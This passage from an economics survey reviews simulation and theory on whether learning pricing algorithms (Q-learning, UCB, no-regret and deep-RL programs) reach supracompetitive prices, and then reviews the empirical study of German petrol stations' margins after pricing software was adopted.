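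In most of the remaining tests, the seller gained a few hundredths of a percent or less. Frick averaged the gain over 100 periods, though the seller cut its price in only one of them, so even a large one-period gain would look small. A seller that earned 20 percent more in one period and faced no punishment would gain 0.2 percent on this measure.

Frick's results considerably weaken the objection about time. At an interest rate of 3.7 percent, more than 80 percent of the present value of a steady profit stream comes after the first 50,000 hours, or about six years. That is still a long time to wait for a result that most sessions didn't reach. It is also longer than the couple of years over which Frick says margins rose in a field study of German petrol stations. With four sellers, punishment took about 100,000 periods to develop.

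The objection about synchronisation remains, because Frick's sellers started the same algorithm at the same time. The demand they faced also never varied. The programs could choose any price within a range, but Frick set the limits of that range using the competitive and monopoly prices, which a real firm wouldn't know.

### Rivals with a different algorithm

Even if two firms would both benefit from using Q-learning, each might do better with a different algorithm. *Artificial Collusion* tests this with Exp3, an established algorithm that raises the probability of prices that have earned well so far. Exp3 ignores the rival's past prices, so it can't punish the rival for cutting them. Its advantage is a mathematical limit on regret that holds whatever the rival does. Regret is how much more the firm would have earned by always charging the single price that turned out best.

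The table shows profit gains when the discount factor is 0.9999. Unlike the profit gain in the 2020 experiment, these figures include profits earned while the programs are still learning.

| The firm's own algorithm | Rival uses Q-learning | Rival uses Exp3 |
|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | 49% | 26% |
| Exp3 | 62% | 37% |

A firm earns more with Exp3 whichever algorithm its rival uses, although both firms would earn more if both used Q-learning. Choosing an algorithm is therefore a prisoner's dilemma, like choosing a price in a single round of competition. At a discount factor of 0.95, the four results lie between 48 and 50 percent, because neither algorithm has time to learn anything useful.

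The comparison covers about 84,500 periods, and at the end the Q-learning program still chooses 71 percent of its prices at random. Exp3 therefore beats a program that is mostly experimenting. The result shows that learning to collude is expensive for a firm whose rival optimises in the meantime, but not how a program that has already learned to collude would fare.

Other studies suggest that such a program would also be vulnerable. In the test by Lopes de Moraes and De Losso, a seller that knew its partner's final strategy and planned the best possible sequence of prices could raise its profit by 17.5 percent on average. Calvano and colleagues found that their programs missed only about 0.2 percent of the available profit. The two figures are not directly comparable, because Lopes de Moraes and De Losso describe the earlier losses as one-step losses and trained most of their own programs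 under a different protocol.

Hettich used a deep Q-network, which replaces the Q-learning table with a neural network. According to the critical review *Algorithmic collusion* (2021), two deep Q-networks learned to collude faster than two ordinary Q-learning programs but earned lower average profits. When a deep Q-network faced an ordinary Q-learning program, it exploited its rival instead of colluding.

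*Exploring Competitive and Collusive Behaviors in Algorithmic Pricing with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Deng, Schiffer and Bichler, 2025) compares ordinary Q-learning with deep Q-networks and with proximal policy optimisation, which adjusts a neural network's pricing strategy in small steps. It uses the logit market and two markets in which the cheaper seller attracts all the buyers, one of which limits how much each seller can supply. The deep-learning programs generally settled closer to competitive prices than the Q-learning programs did. They also quickly outperformed Q-learning programs that had trained in advance, and mixing the two deep-learning methods tended to make high prices even less likely.

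These results support the objection about unlike rivals. They also contradict the assumption that if simple algorithms collude, advanced ones must collude more. But deep learning doesn't reliably lead to competition. In Frick's simulations, proximal policy optimisation reached a profit gain of more than 80 percent in about 5,000 periods, or seven months if prices are set hourly. Its high prices did not depend on what rivals charged, so a rival could have undercut them without punishment.

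Differences in settings may matter less than differences in algorithms. Den Boer, Meylahn and Schinkel themselves expect the 2020 result to hold if each firm independently chooses its learning and exploration rates within reasonable bounds. They are less confident that it would hold if the firms' algorithms started at different times. Deng and colleagues found that Q-learning programs with higher learning rates consistently earned more than their rivals, which would give firms a reason to move away from identical settings.

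### Too little exploration

Ibrahim Abada and Xavier Lambin offer a reason why better learners might collude less. In their simulations of an electricity market, Q-learning programs behaved as though they were colluding. *Learning to Charge More* (2025) reports that Abada and Lambin attribute this to imperfect exploration rather than to the algorithms' sophistication. A program that has explored too little may keep its price high because it hasn't discovered that undercutting is profitable. In later work with Nikolay Tchakarov, they found that more sophisticated algorithms returned to competitive prices.

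*Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition* (2024) also cites an analysis in which Q-learning programs with enough random exploration did not collude. *Artificial Collusion* supports this finding mathematically. If a rival prices at random often enough, the only equilibrium is a fixed price that ignores the rival's last move.

The two-price simulations complicate this explanation. When exploration declined more slowly, so that the programs explored more in total, the share of pairs that reached a collusive equilibrium rose to 55 percent. Frequent exploration evidently prevents collusion while it lasts, but exploring for longer before stopping gives programs more chances to find a collusive equilibrium. Too little exploration can explain high prices that a rival could profitably undercut, but it is a poor explanation for the pairs in which both programs had learned best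 replies.

### Choosing among trained programs

*Artificial Collusion* sets a demanding standard for future experiments. Demand should be random and unknown to the firms, the programs' starts should not be synchronised, and researchers should measure the profit that firms care about. A colluding program should also perform well against reasonable competitive rivals. To do so, it would have to distinguish whether a rival's high price is an invitation to collude or a mistake it can exploit.

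*Algorithmic Collusion at Test Time* (2026) addresses the last requirement by making the choice of program part of the game. Luo, Schoepflin and Wang trained many pairs of pricing programs, then sorted the resulting strategies by how well each cooperated with its training partner and how well it did against a rival playing the best reply to it. A program that always charges the high price cooperates well, but a rival can exploit it. A program that copies its rival's last move can make cooperation the rival's best reply.

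Each firm in the study chooses a type of trained strategy and a rule for updating it during play, such as a learning rate. It then plays a limited number of periods against a rival that has made its own choice. The researchers simulated many such pairings and looked for combinations of choices in which neither firm would gain by choosing differently.

When the two sellers had equal costs, every kind of algorithm tested, including Q-learning and language models, reached a collusive outcome in at least one such combination. Some Q-learning strategies kept colluding even with a rival that played its best reply. This weakens the claim that a rational firm would never choose a colluding program. Most Q-learning strategies may be easy to exploit, but a firm that has trained many can select a robust one.

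Even if a collusive equilibrium exists, firms may not reach it, since competitive equilibria may exist as well. The study also assumes that training costs nothing and can take unlimited time, so it doesn't address how a firm would learn demand beforehand. Among Q-learning strategies, collusion declined when the sellers interacted for fewer periods or began with pessimistic estimates of future profit, as a firm might if it doubted that its rival would cooperate.

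Unequal costs substantially reduced collusion when Luo and colleagues let each seller choose the strategy that served it best. The effect was larger than in the 2020 experiment, where both sellers had to use the same algorithm and settings.

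## High prices from algorithms that do not punish

A program that ignores its rival's prices can't punish a price cut. In simulations, such programs have nevertheless reached prices well above the competitive level, and sometimes the monopoly price. Some misjudge demand because they attribute the effect of a rival's price to their own price. Others never learn what a different price would have earned. High prices can persist even when each seller has the best possible program given the other's and neither program threatens to punish a price cut.

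### Experiments that move together

Suppose two sellers have no costs, and each sells 10 − 2p + r units, where p is its own price and r is its rival's. A seller that knows this formula earns the most by charging (10 + r)/4. If both do this, each charges the competitive price of 3.33 and earns about 22.2. If both charge the monopoly price of 5, each earns 25.

Suppose neither seller looks at its rival's price. Each fits a straight line to its own past prices and sales, then charges the price the line predicts will be most profitable. If the two prices have varied independently, each seller correctly finds that raising its price by 1 loses two sales. The rival's average price only shifts the line upwards, and both sellers settle at 3.33 even though their models leave out the competitor.

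If the two prices have always moved together, r equals p and each seller's records show sales of 10 − p. It estimates a slope of minus 1 instead of minus 2 and chooses 5. In between, the price depends on how closely the rival's price has followed the seller's own:

| Average change in rival's price when own price rises by 1 | Estimated slope | Price on which both settle |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −2 | 3.33 |
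| 0.5 | −1.5 | 4.00 |
| 1 | −1 | 5.00 |

A seller charging 5 could earn more by cutting its price to 3.75. If its rival stayed at 5, it would sell 7.5 units and earn 28.1. But it expects from its own line to sell only 6.25 units and earn 23.4, so it has no reason to try. It also can't see the mistake in its records, because at a price of 5 it sells exactly the 5 units it expected.

Hansen, Misra and Pai (2021), in *Algorithmic Collusion: Supra-Competitive Prices via Independent Algorithms*, show how prices can become correlated in the first place. Their sellers use an algorithm called UCB, short for upper confidence bound, which gives each price a score:

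score = average profit at this price + √(2 ln t / n)

Here t is the number of periods so far and n is the number of times the program has charged this price. The program always charges the price with the highest score, so it returns to prices that have earned well and to prices it has rarely tried. UCB is guaranteed to find the best price for a monopolist eventually, but like Q-learning, it loses that guarantee when a competitor is learning too.

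With two possible prices and no noise in demand, two UCB programs make identical choices from the third period on. Each begins by trying both prices once. If one starts high and the other starts low, they swap in the second period. Either way, their records are identical after two periods, so they choose the same price in every later period and neither observes the profit from charging the low price alone. Each comes to choose the high price more often because profit is higher when both charge the high price than when both charge the low one.

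Noise breaks this pattern because it gives the two programs different records. In the main simulations, sellers chose among 91 prices for 2 million periods, in a market with a competitive price of 0.40 and a monopoly price of 0.80. Long-run prices were statistically indistinguishable from the competitive price when demand was very noisy, and from the monopoly price when there was little noise. As noise fell, the share of simulations in which the two sellers' prices ended within one cent of each other rose from 3 to 69 percent.

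Hansen and colleagues also manipulated the correlation directly. When both programs experimented at random in 1 percent of periods and otherwise charged the price with the best average profit, prices were competitive at every level of noise. When one seller used UCB and the other matched its price, they reached the monopoly price at every level of noise. These controls are good evidence that correlation causes the high prices. But the result depends on noise staying low. When the researchers let the noise grow over time in the online appendix, median prices stayed between 0.44 and 0.53.

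### Correlation from independent experiments

Two identical UCB programs are a special case, open to the objection that real rivals use different software. In *Misspecified Estimate-then-Optimize Leads to Supra-Competitive Prices*, Baek, Farias and Wu (2026) find that correlation can also arise when sellers experiment independently. Their sellers first charge random prices, much as a firm might have varied its prices by hand before it bought software. Each seller then stops experimenting. In every period, it fits a line to its own prices and sales and charges the price that looks most profitable.

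In the example above, suppose both sellers start with random prices around 2. Each correctly estimates a slope of minus 2 and raises its price to 3. Because both do so at once, each sees its sales fall from 8 to 7 instead of the 6 it expected. Each then infers from the new data that customers are less sensitive to price than it had thought, and raises its price further.

Baek and colleagues prove that prices end up above the competitive level if, given the sellers' starting average prices, every seller's best reply is to charge more than its own average, or every seller's is to charge less. This condition holds when the averages are similar and on the same side of the competitive level. For example, averages of 2 and 2.5 meet it because both sellers would want to charge more, but 3 and 4 do not because one seller would want to charge more and the other less. With two sellers, at least a quarter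 of all possible starting pairs meet the condition. The theorem assumes that demand is linear, the sellers are symmetric, and both the experimental phase and the later phase are very long.

Suppose both sellers start at the same average price and vary their prices only slightly around it. The theory predicts that they will stay there if that average is between the competitive and monopoly prices, but will rise all the way to the monopoly price if it is below the competitive price. In the example, sellers that start at 4 stay at 4, while sellers that start at 2 end up at 5. Unusually low starting prices can therefore lead to the worst result for buyers.

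Earlier work had shown only that such outcomes were possible. According to the same online appendix, William Cooper and colleagues proved in 2015 that the price sellers reach depends on what they already know about their demand. Sellers who know the slope and learn only the intercept reach the competitive price, while those who know the intercept and learn only the slope reach the monopoly price. Sellers who must learn both can end up above or below the competitive price, depending on where they start.

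Baek and colleagues also simulated the rental market of Greater Boston, with varied apartments, varied tenants and a more realistic demand formula. Prices again rose above the competitive benchmark fairly quickly. The simulation can't test whether Boston's actual rents are too high, because the researchers chose the model's costs so that observed rents would equal the competitive benchmark.

In *Oblivious Learning and Collusive Pricing* (Wu and Zeevi, 2026), sellers also estimate linear demand, but they add an independent random amount to every price. If these random changes never fade, prices converge to the competitive level even when all sellers ignore each other. If the changes fade, prices can settle at many different levels. Of three simulated runs with identical settings, one ended near the competitive price, one ended near the monopoly price, and one had no clear outcome.

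Wu and Zeevi argue that sellers will be pushed to experiment with their prices permanently. The seller whose price varies most learns its demand well, while the others go on losing revenue, so each has a reason to experiment more than its rivals. But this is costly. A seller that includes rivals' prices in its model avoids the cost and earns more in the long run than one that ignores them. In their analysis, every seller therefore does best to include rivals' prices, and prices become competitive.

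The two 2026 papers mostly disagree about what firms do. A firm that tests prices for a few months and then trusts its estimates resembles the sellers in Baek and colleagues' model, while one that never stops testing, or that buys data on its competitors, resembles those in Wu and Zeevi's. Wu and Zeevi's argument about incentives also concerns long-run revenue, and a firm might not notice a loss that does not show up in its own data.

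### Learning only about the price just charged

An ordinary Q-learning program updates its estimate only for the action it has just taken. *Artificial Intelligence and Spontaneous Collusion* (Banchio and Mantegazza, 2022) shows that this can link two programs' estimates even if their experiments are independent and neither has any memory of past play. The paper calls this effect spontaneous coupling.

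They first study a simple investment game in which two players, Alice and Bob, each have $2 and can keep it or put it in a shared pool. The pool grows by a factor g, between 1 and 2, and the players split it equally. If g is 1.8, each ends up with $3.60 if both invest and $2 if neither does. If only one invests, the investor gets $1.80 and the other player gets $3.80. Each player always does better by keeping the money, just as a firm does by undercutting in a single round of price competition.

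Two Q-learning programs nevertheless spend most of their time investing. While both invest, each occasionally tries keeping its money and earns a little more, so its estimate of what keeping earns gradually rises. Eventually one program switches. The other now earns only $1.80 from investing and soon switches too. Both then earn $2, and because they keep their money in almost every period, their estimates for keeping fall quickly. They rarely invest, so their estimates for investing hardly change and still mostly reflect the time when both invested. Before long, investing looks better again and both return to it.

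The two programs return to investing at nearly the same time, so neither learns how badly investing does when the other keeps its money. The programs can't be punishing each other, since they don't remember what happened, even though the brief period of keeping looks like a punishment.

More exploration can stop this cycle. Banchio and Mantegazza calculate that cooperation disappears when the share of random choices reaches

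1 − √((2 − g)/g).

At a g of 1.8, that is two thirds of all choices, far more than the 10 percent or less that researchers usually use. At a g of 1.2, where cooperation is less rewarding, 18 percent is enough. The formula assumes that both programs start with the same estimates and treats learning as a smooth process of many tiny updates. If the starting estimates differ, the system becomes chaotic, although its average behaviour in simulations is similar.

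The same mechanism can keep prices high. Banchio and Mantegazza use it to explain simulations by Asker, Fershtman and Pakes, who compared Q-learning programs that update the estimated value of only the price just charged with programs that update the estimates for every price. They illustrate the difference with two sellers that have no costs and can charge either 2 or 0.5. Buyers purchase 3 − p units at the lower price p, and sellers with equal prices share the sales.

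| Rival's price | Profit from charging 2 | Profit from charging 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.00 | 1.25 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.625 |

A program that updates its estimate only for the price it charges may keep an estimate of 1.00 for the high price throughout a price war. As the war lowers its estimate for the low price to 0.625, the high price looks attractive again. A program that updates its estimates for both prices calculates that charging the high price of 2 would have earned nothing against a rival charging 0.5. Its estimate for the high price therefore falls towards zero, and it does not return to that price.

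Asker and colleagues found the same contrast with 100 possible prices. Programs that updated their estimate only for the price they had charged reached supracompetitive prices, while those that updated their estimates for every price reached competitive ones. The programs gave no weight to future profits, so fear of retaliation can't explain the high prices.

Banchio and Mantegazza prove two general results about programs that learn equally fast about every action. If one action is best whatever the others do, such a program learns to choose it, even against rivals that use different algorithms. The proof requires rivals to keep trying all their actions occasionally, unless the program's best action is always strictly better than the alternatives. The second result covers games where no action is always best, but it requires all players to learn equally fast about every action and explore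 only a little. They then learn to choose only actions that survive repeated elimination of those that are always worse than some alternative. In price competition, this leaves only prices at or very near the competitive level.

To learn equally fast about every price, a seller would usually have to calculate counterfactual profits, which are what it would have earned at the prices it didn't charge. It can do this only if it knows its rival's price and how demand responds to both sellers' prices. Learning programs are most useful to sellers that lack this information, but those sellers are also the most exposed to coupling.

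Coupling may also explain why the programs that Waltman and Kaymak simulated in 2008 restricted output even without memory or concern for the future. *The Illusion of Collusion* (2024) describes them as the same class of algorithm that Banchio and Mantegazza study. But in the 2020 experiment by Calvano and colleagues, removing memory eliminated most of the extra profit. The programs in that experiment explored extensively before their behavior stabilized, which may have prevented lasting coupling.

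### A learner and a rival that optimises against it

In the cases so far, prices were high because the algorithms had poor information about what other prices would earn. *Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats* (Arunachaleswaran, Collina and colleagues, 2024) studies a case in which this information is good. One seller, the learner, uses a no-regret algorithm, meaning that its average regret approaches zero over time whatever its rival does. The other seller, the optimiser, chooses its program knowing how the learner behaves. Both sellers have zero costs, the seller with the lower price serves the whole market, and buyers will pay any price up to 1. The competitive price is close to zero and the monopoly price is 1.

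Suppose the optimiser picks a price at random between 0 and 1 in every period, regardless of what the learner does. If the learner charges p, it makes a sale with probability 1 − p and earns p × (1 − p) on average. This average is highest when p is 0.5, so a no-regret learner will charge about 0.5 in nearly every period. The optimiser then makes a sale whenever its own price is below 0.5. On average, the optimiser earns 0.125 and the learner earns 0.25, so buyers pay 0.375.

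The optimiser can do better than random pricing by choosing high prices more often, as long as the learner has no reason to undercut them all. With continuous prices, its best fixed pattern is to charge more than p with probability 0.37/p, for every p from 0.37 up to 1. The learner then earns 0.37 at any price in that range, and a tiny adjustment by the optimiser leads the learner to choose a price near the top. Both sellers earn about 0.37 and buyers pay about 0.74 on average, which matches the numerical results of Arunachaleswaran and colleagues.

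The paper's main theorem is that average prices stay well above zero, however finely the sellers can adjust prices, whenever the optimiser earns at least as much as it would by pricing at random. Both sellers share in the gains. The profit that the proof guarantees the optimiser is under 1 percent of monopoly profit, because the proof uses loose bounds. The theorem also assumes at least 20 possible prices, a very long period of competition, and sellers that observe the probabilities with which their rival chooses each price. The paper proves a similar result for logit demand without an outside option, if buyers are sensitive enough to price differences.

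The sellers may have no reason to change their programs. A stricter kind of learner has no swap regret, which means it couldn't have earned noticeably more by replacing every use of one price with some other price. If such a learner faces an optimiser using the best fixed pattern, each program is approximately the best possible reply to the other, even among programs that could make threats. This equilibrium contains no explicit threat and no failure to optimise, although Calvano and colleagues treat high prices as the result of either punishment or such a failure.

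### Programs that abandon inferior prices

Two learners may compete even though a learner and an optimiser do not. Arunachaleswaran and colleagues prove that prices become competitive if both sellers use mean-based no-regret algorithms and the seller with the lower price serves the whole market. These algorithms rarely choose a price whose average profit has been clearly lower than another's. The guarantee may take effect extremely late, because with k possible prices the required number of periods grows in proportion to k to the power 3k, which is about 10⁷⁸ for 20 prices.

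In *Domination-Avoiding Learning Agents Cannot Collude* (June 2026), Noam Nisan and Emmanuel Zerah extended this result to logit demand and a much wider class of algorithms. They call a price empirically dominated if some other price would have earned more in almost every period so far. A domination-avoiding algorithm learns to almost never choose such a price. This is a weaker requirement than avoiding every price with low average earnings, and both no-swap-regret and mean-based algorithms meet it.

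In the standard market, a program earns more at 1.70 than at any higher price on the list, whatever its rival charges. Both programs therefore gradually abandon prices above 1.70. Once they have, every price above 1.58 is inferior, and they abandon those too. The upper limit falls next to 1.55 and then to 1.51, close to the competitive price of 1.47. The theorem guarantees that the share of periods in which prices lie within two steps of the competitive price approaches 100 percent. It assumes two symmetric sellers with logit demand, both using domination-avoiding programs, and a finite list of prices that extends above and below the competitive price.

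A domination-avoiding program still ends up competing even if it has memory and keeps separate records for each of finitely many situations, such as the rival's last price. The result does not apply to Q-learning because Q-learning gives weight to future profits, whereas a domination-avoiding program will abandon a price that keeps losing in the short run. Nisan and Zerah see this as the main limitation of their result, since a sufficiently clever program would not satisfy the definition.

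A limit on ordinary regret, which computer scientists call external regret, is not enough to prevent high prices. Nisan and Zerah prove this for a logit market with zero costs, a competitive price of 2, and buyers who must purchase from one of the two sellers at any price. Suppose both sellers charge 10 in 99 percent of periods and 990 in the other 1 percent, always at the same time. Each earns 9.90 on average. A seller that had always charged 8 would have earned about 7.06, and one that had always charged 983, to undercut the rare high price, would have earned about 9.82. No fixed price would have earned either seller more than 9.90, so neither has any regret, although both always charge at least five times the competitive price.

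This example depends on perfectly coordinated prices and captive buyers. The theorem shows that some regret-minimising programs can sustain such prices, but two standard ones did not do so in Nisan and Zerah's simulations. Both converged to the competitive price in the market used in the 2020 experiment.

### Whether "collusion" is the right word

Researchers use the word "collusion" in conflicting ways. Banchio and Mantegazza call coupling a form of collusion because its results look the same as those of sellers who punish each other but can't observe each other perfectly. *Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition* also uses "algorithmic collusion" for any supracompetitive outcome, though it acknowledges that collusion in the narrower sense requires several firms' behaviour to sustain the high price jointly. It cites the argument that high prices harm buyers, whatever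 strategies or learning methods produce them.

Jason Hartline argues the opposite, that some high prices are better described as non-competitive behaviour by individual firms. His survey, *The Economics of No-regret Learning Algorithms* (2026), attributes one group of them to statistical mistakes by programs with the wrong model. This description fits correlated experiments well. In the example with a monopoly price of 5, each seller could earn 12.5 percent more by cutting its price if the other kept its price the same. It doesn't cut its price because it has misjudged demand, and it would do the same even if it didn't know it had a rival.

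*Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats* presents a harder case. Suppose prices run from 0.01 to 1 in steps of 0.01, and the learner has settled on 0.98. The optimiser could charge 0.97 and earn 0.97 in the next period, instead of its usual average of 0.37. But if it did so repeatedly, the learner would lower its own price because lower prices would then earn more. The optimiser keeps its prices high partly to avoid this reaction. Arunachaleswaran and colleagues suggest widening the definition of algorithmic collusion to include such strategies. It is reasonable to call this tacit collusion because the sellers' reactions to each other sustain the price, even though the learner's price cuts are not meant as punishment.

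When high prices come from correlated experiments or coupling, "supracompetitive pricing" is a more accurate term than "collusion". The difference affects the remedy, because better information about demand or rivals can make a seller that prices high by mistake compete, but may help a colluding seller detect price cuts.

The mistake may be deliberate. Hansen and colleagues point out that firms may jointly benefit from being "willfully misspecified", that is, from choosing programs that ignore rivals. *Algorithmic Collusion is Algorithm Orchestration* (2025) argues that algorithms collude only if their designers coordinate the settings, which would make it explicit collusion. That is plausible for programs that must match closely. It is less convincing for the sellers Baek and colleagues studied, because fitting a line to past sales is so ordinary that two firms could easily choose it independently.

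## German petrol stations after pricing software arrived

Researchers studying a real market usually don't know which algorithms firms use or what prices would be without them, whereas in a simulation they choose the algorithms and can calculate the competitive price. Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024) tried to work around both problems in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition: Empirical Evidence from the German Retail Gasoline Market*. They studied how margins, the gap between retail and wholesale prices, changed at German petrol stations after pricing software became widely available in 2017. Margins rose at stations that adopted the software, but only if they had local competitors. In markets with two or three stations, margins rose only where every station had adopted it.

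The *Journal of Political Economy* published the study in 2024, after several drafts with different figures. Clark and Ershov (2023), two of its four authors, summarised the accepted version. The details below come from that summary except where another version is cited.

### Public prices

Since August 2013, German petrol stations have had to report every price change in real time to the government's Market Transparency Unit for Fuels. Apps, websites and car navigation systems then show the prices to drivers. According to the study's December 2020 draft, the authorities introduced the rule because they were worried about tacit collusion and high prices. Researchers disagree about whether the rule lowered prices.

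The rule also lets pricing software detect every rival's price changes almost immediately, so a station can't cut its price in secret. The same reports gave the researchers a record of prices at every station in the country.

Developers disclose little about how their software works. Their promotional material describes programs that train on past prices, sales and costs, then keep adjusting as new sales come in. Developers also say that a large majority of customers let the programs run without human intervention. The researchers had no access to the programs and couldn't check these claims.

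### Inferring which stations adopted

No public record shows which stations bought the software, or when. Assad and colleagues therefore looked for structural breaks, which are sudden and lasting changes in a station's behaviour. They used four markers that they expected the software to affect:

- how many times a day the station changed its price
- how quickly it responded to competitors' price changes
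- how it responded to shocks in the price of crude oil
- how it responded to local weather shocks

For each marker, the researchers tested every week as a possible break date. They used a number called the F-statistic to measure how much better the data fit a model in which behaviour changed that week than one in which it never changed. The week with the highest F-statistic was the best candidate. A station counted as an adopter if its best candidates for at least two of the four markers fell within four weeks of each other.

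About 20 percent of stations met this condition, and most of the breaks occurred in the summer of 2017. The timing is better evidence of adoption than the 20 percent figure, because some breaks will fall close together by chance, but chance alone wouldn't concentrate them in the months when developers were introducing the software.

The method detects changes in pricing behaviour, not software purchases. If a chain had moved pricing decisions from station managers to a central office that summer, its stations might have shown similar breaks without any learning program. The number of stations counted as adopters also depends on the choice of markers. The December 2020 draft used three (the number of price changes, their average size and the response time to rivals) and classified about 30 percent of stations as adopters.

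### Why the researchers used the headquarters' decision

Comparing the margins of adopters and other stations could be misleading. A capable manager might buy the software and also earn higher margins for other reasons, or a station might adopt because competition in its area had changed. The researchers therefore needed an instrument, something that makes a station more likely to adopt the software but affects its margin only through adoption.

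The researchers predicted a station's adoption from whether its brand's headquarters had adopted the software. Brands had helped their stations pay for earlier technology, such as electronic payment, and might do the same for pricing software. A station could then adopt because of its brand's support, regardless of its own manager or local market. Since headquarters' decisions weren't public either, the researchers used the share of each brand's stations that had adopted as a proxy. They estimated how well this share predicted adoption at each station, then how margins varied with predicted adoption. With this method, they found that adoption raised margins by roughly 15 percent.

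The instrument fails if headquarters changed something else at the same time. A brand that introduced pricing software might also have told its stations to stop starting price wars, and the estimated effect of the software would then include the effect of that instruction. As a check, the December 2020 draft used the availability and quality of local broadband as an alternative instrument, because most pricing software runs in the cloud and needs a fast connection. The estimated effects were similar in kind but somewhat larger. A brand's national strategy is unlikely to explain this result, although areas with good broadband may differ in other ways that affect margins.

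### Margins rose only where every station adopted

Higher margins alone don't show that competition weakened, because the software may predict demand better and so identify when a station can charge more. A station without local competitors could also benefit from better predictions, but it has nobody to collude with. The researchers therefore compared stations with and without local competitors.

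The December 2020 draft treated a station as a monopoly if its postcode area contained no other. Adoption raised margins by 0.9 cents per litre at stations with competitors. At monopoly stations, it had no statistically significant effect on average margins, and the highest prices fell. The published article also reports that margins increased only at stations with competitors. Some stations classed as monopolies probably compete with one just outside their postcode area, but this would make the two groups look more alike, so it can't easily explain the difference.

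In markets with two or three stations, margins rose by almost 40 percent where every station adopted the software, relative to markets where none did. Margins did not rise where only some stations adopted it. This suggests that the software's effect on margins depended on how the programs interacted. If it had raised margins by predicting demand better, a station should have benefited even when its rival still set prices by hand.

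According to the December 2020 draft, when both stations in a two-station market adopted the software, margins rose by 3.2 cents per litre and prices by 4 cents. The higher price adds €2 to the cost of filling a 50-litre tank.

The estimates changed as the researchers revised the study. An earlier version, a 2020 working paper from Queen's University in Canada, gave a smaller increase for markets where both stations adopted the software. MSI (2024), a marketing research institute, gives a lower figure than the 2023 summary in its announcement of a July 2024 webinar by Ershov.

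| Version | Stations classified as adopters | Average rise in margins after adoption | Rise where all stations adopted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 working paper | not stated in abstract | 9%, only in markets with competitors | 28% (two stations) |
| December 2020 draft | about 30% | about 9% | about 38% (two stations) |
| Clark and Ershov's 2023 summary | about 20% | about 15% | almost 40% (two or three stations) |
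| 2024 webinar announcement | not stated | not stated | 30% (two or three stations) |

The abstract of the published article gives no effect sizes. The 2023 summary describes the accepted text, so its figures are probably the closest to the final ones, but the webinar took place after publication. An increase of 30 to 40 percent is therefore a reasonable reading. The revisions changed the size of the estimate more than the conclusion, since the working paper, the December draft and the published article all report that margins did not rise where only some stations adopted the software.

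### The delay of about a year

In the December 2020 draft, margins began to rise only about a year after every station in a market had adopted the software. The researchers took this delay as evidence that the programs had to learn that undercutting didn't pay. If the programs were simply bad at competing, margins should have risen as soon as stations switched them on.

Around the same time, in markets where both stations had adopted the software, a station became more likely to cut its price immediately after its rival did, but no more likely to follow a price increase. The more expensive station also became less likely to undercut the cheaper one.

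A rival's fast response can discourage price cuts even if it only matches them. Suppose two stations each sell 500 litres an hour at a margin of 11 cents, so each earns €55 an hour. One cuts its price by 1 cent, attracts another 200 litres an hour and earns €70. Once its rival matches the cut, each sells 500 litres again and earns €50. If the rival takes six hours to respond, the first station gains €90, enough to make up for 18 hours at the lower margin. If the rival responds in ten minutes, the gain is only €2.50, which makes up for half an hour.

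Clark and Ershov call the observed behaviour "somewhat analogous" to punishment or price matching. The evidence is weaker than in the simulation by Calvano and colleagues, who could force a program to cut its price and observe the whole response. The German finding is also partly a result of the method, because the researchers used faster responses to rivals as a sign of adoption. The method doesn't explain why stations became quicker to follow price cuts but not price increases, or why the change came so long after adoption.

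The delay is consistent with programs learning to collude, but it has other possible explanations. Managers may have needed a year to trust the software and stop overriding it, or developers may have adjusted it after seeing the first results. Some of Frick's simulated programs learned to punish price cuts within 50,000 periods, but a year has only 8,760 hours. If the German programs did learn to collude, they probably had a head start from historical data or the combined experience of many stations.

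The data also cover only a short period of higher margins. The December 2020 draft used data through 2018. If all stations in a market adopted the software in mid-2017 and margins began to rise a year later, only about six months of data remain after the rise began.

### Petrol stations that learned to coordinate without such software

People can also learn to coordinate petrol prices, though it can take them a long time. In *Learning to Coordinate* (2019), the economists David Byrne and Nicolas de Roos examined 15 years of station prices in Perth, Australia, where a public scheme also made prices transparent. BP, a leading chain there, experimented with its prices and established a pattern that rivals could recognise. Prices jumped on Thursdays and then fell by about two cents per litre a day until the next jump. As the other chains adopted this pattern, price competition weakened and margins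 rose.

BP's pattern of a fixed day and a fixed daily cut was simple enough for rivals to understand without discussion, which helped solve the coordination problem that repeated-game theory leaves open.

According to the December 2020 draft, the margin increases in Germany were similar in size to those found in earlier research on coordination between petrol stations, including the study of Perth. That research also includes work by Robert Clark and Jean-François Houde on an explicit cartel. The German increase is therefore large enough to have resulted from collusion, but its size does not show whether any collusion was tacit.

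Perth also shows why a slow rise in margins doesn't prove that software was learning. Better evidence for the software's role in Germany is that margins rose where all stations had adopted it but not where only some had. A human price leader could produce that pattern only if its influence happened to coincide with adoption. Large brands could have introduced the software and a new pricing strategy together, but that explanation is more complicated.

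### Whether rivals used the same supplier

The researchers did not observe which program each station used. Two rivals with different programs would resemble the independent sellers in the 2020 experiment. If both used the same supplier's program, one developer would have decided how each responded to the other. *Algorithmic collusion*, the 2021 critical review, rated the 2020 version of the study as "weak positive" evidence and noted that it was unclear whether stations used the same algorithm.

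Joseph Harrington, the economist whose definition of collusion Calvano and colleagues adopted, treats the study as evidence about shared software. Harrington (2024) says that stations in Germany widely adopted software from a2i Systems. In *A Data Analytics Company as the Hub in a Hub-and-Spoke Cartel*, Harrington (2026) cites the German study as showing that a third party's pricing algorithm raised petrol prices, which goes further than the study itself. If one supplier had many customers, some neighbouring stations probably shared it, but the stations whose margins rose may not have been among them.

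A shared supplier could raise prices without any agreement between the stations. Harrington describes how a supplier could do this without its customers' request or knowledge, for example by designing a program to charge more when nearby rivals also use it. Prices could also rise without the supplier intending it, because identical programs with similar data may run correlated experiments like those that raised prices in simulations by Hansen and colleagues.

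Harrington proposes a test for an unlawful agreement between a supplier and its customers. Customers' prices should rise with the share of competitors that use the supplier's program if there is an agreement, while his analysis predicts that average prices won't change with that share if there is none. The German results seem to fit an agreement, but they don't prove one. Independent programs that had learned to collude tacitly would produce the same pattern, because tacit collusion also requires rivals to take part. The test is informative only if investigators already know that the stations share a supplier.

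Clark and Ershov therefore recommend that competition authorities take a census of which petrol stations use which pricing software. They say they know of no direct evidence of anticompetitive behaviour by any software company or petrol brand in the study. The question has also arisen outside Germany. Harrington mentions investigations in Brazil and Canada, and ArentFox Schiff's *California's New Algorithmic Pricing Law Is Focus of Gas Station Antitrust Lawsuit* describes a class action filed in June 2026 over shared software at Californian stations.

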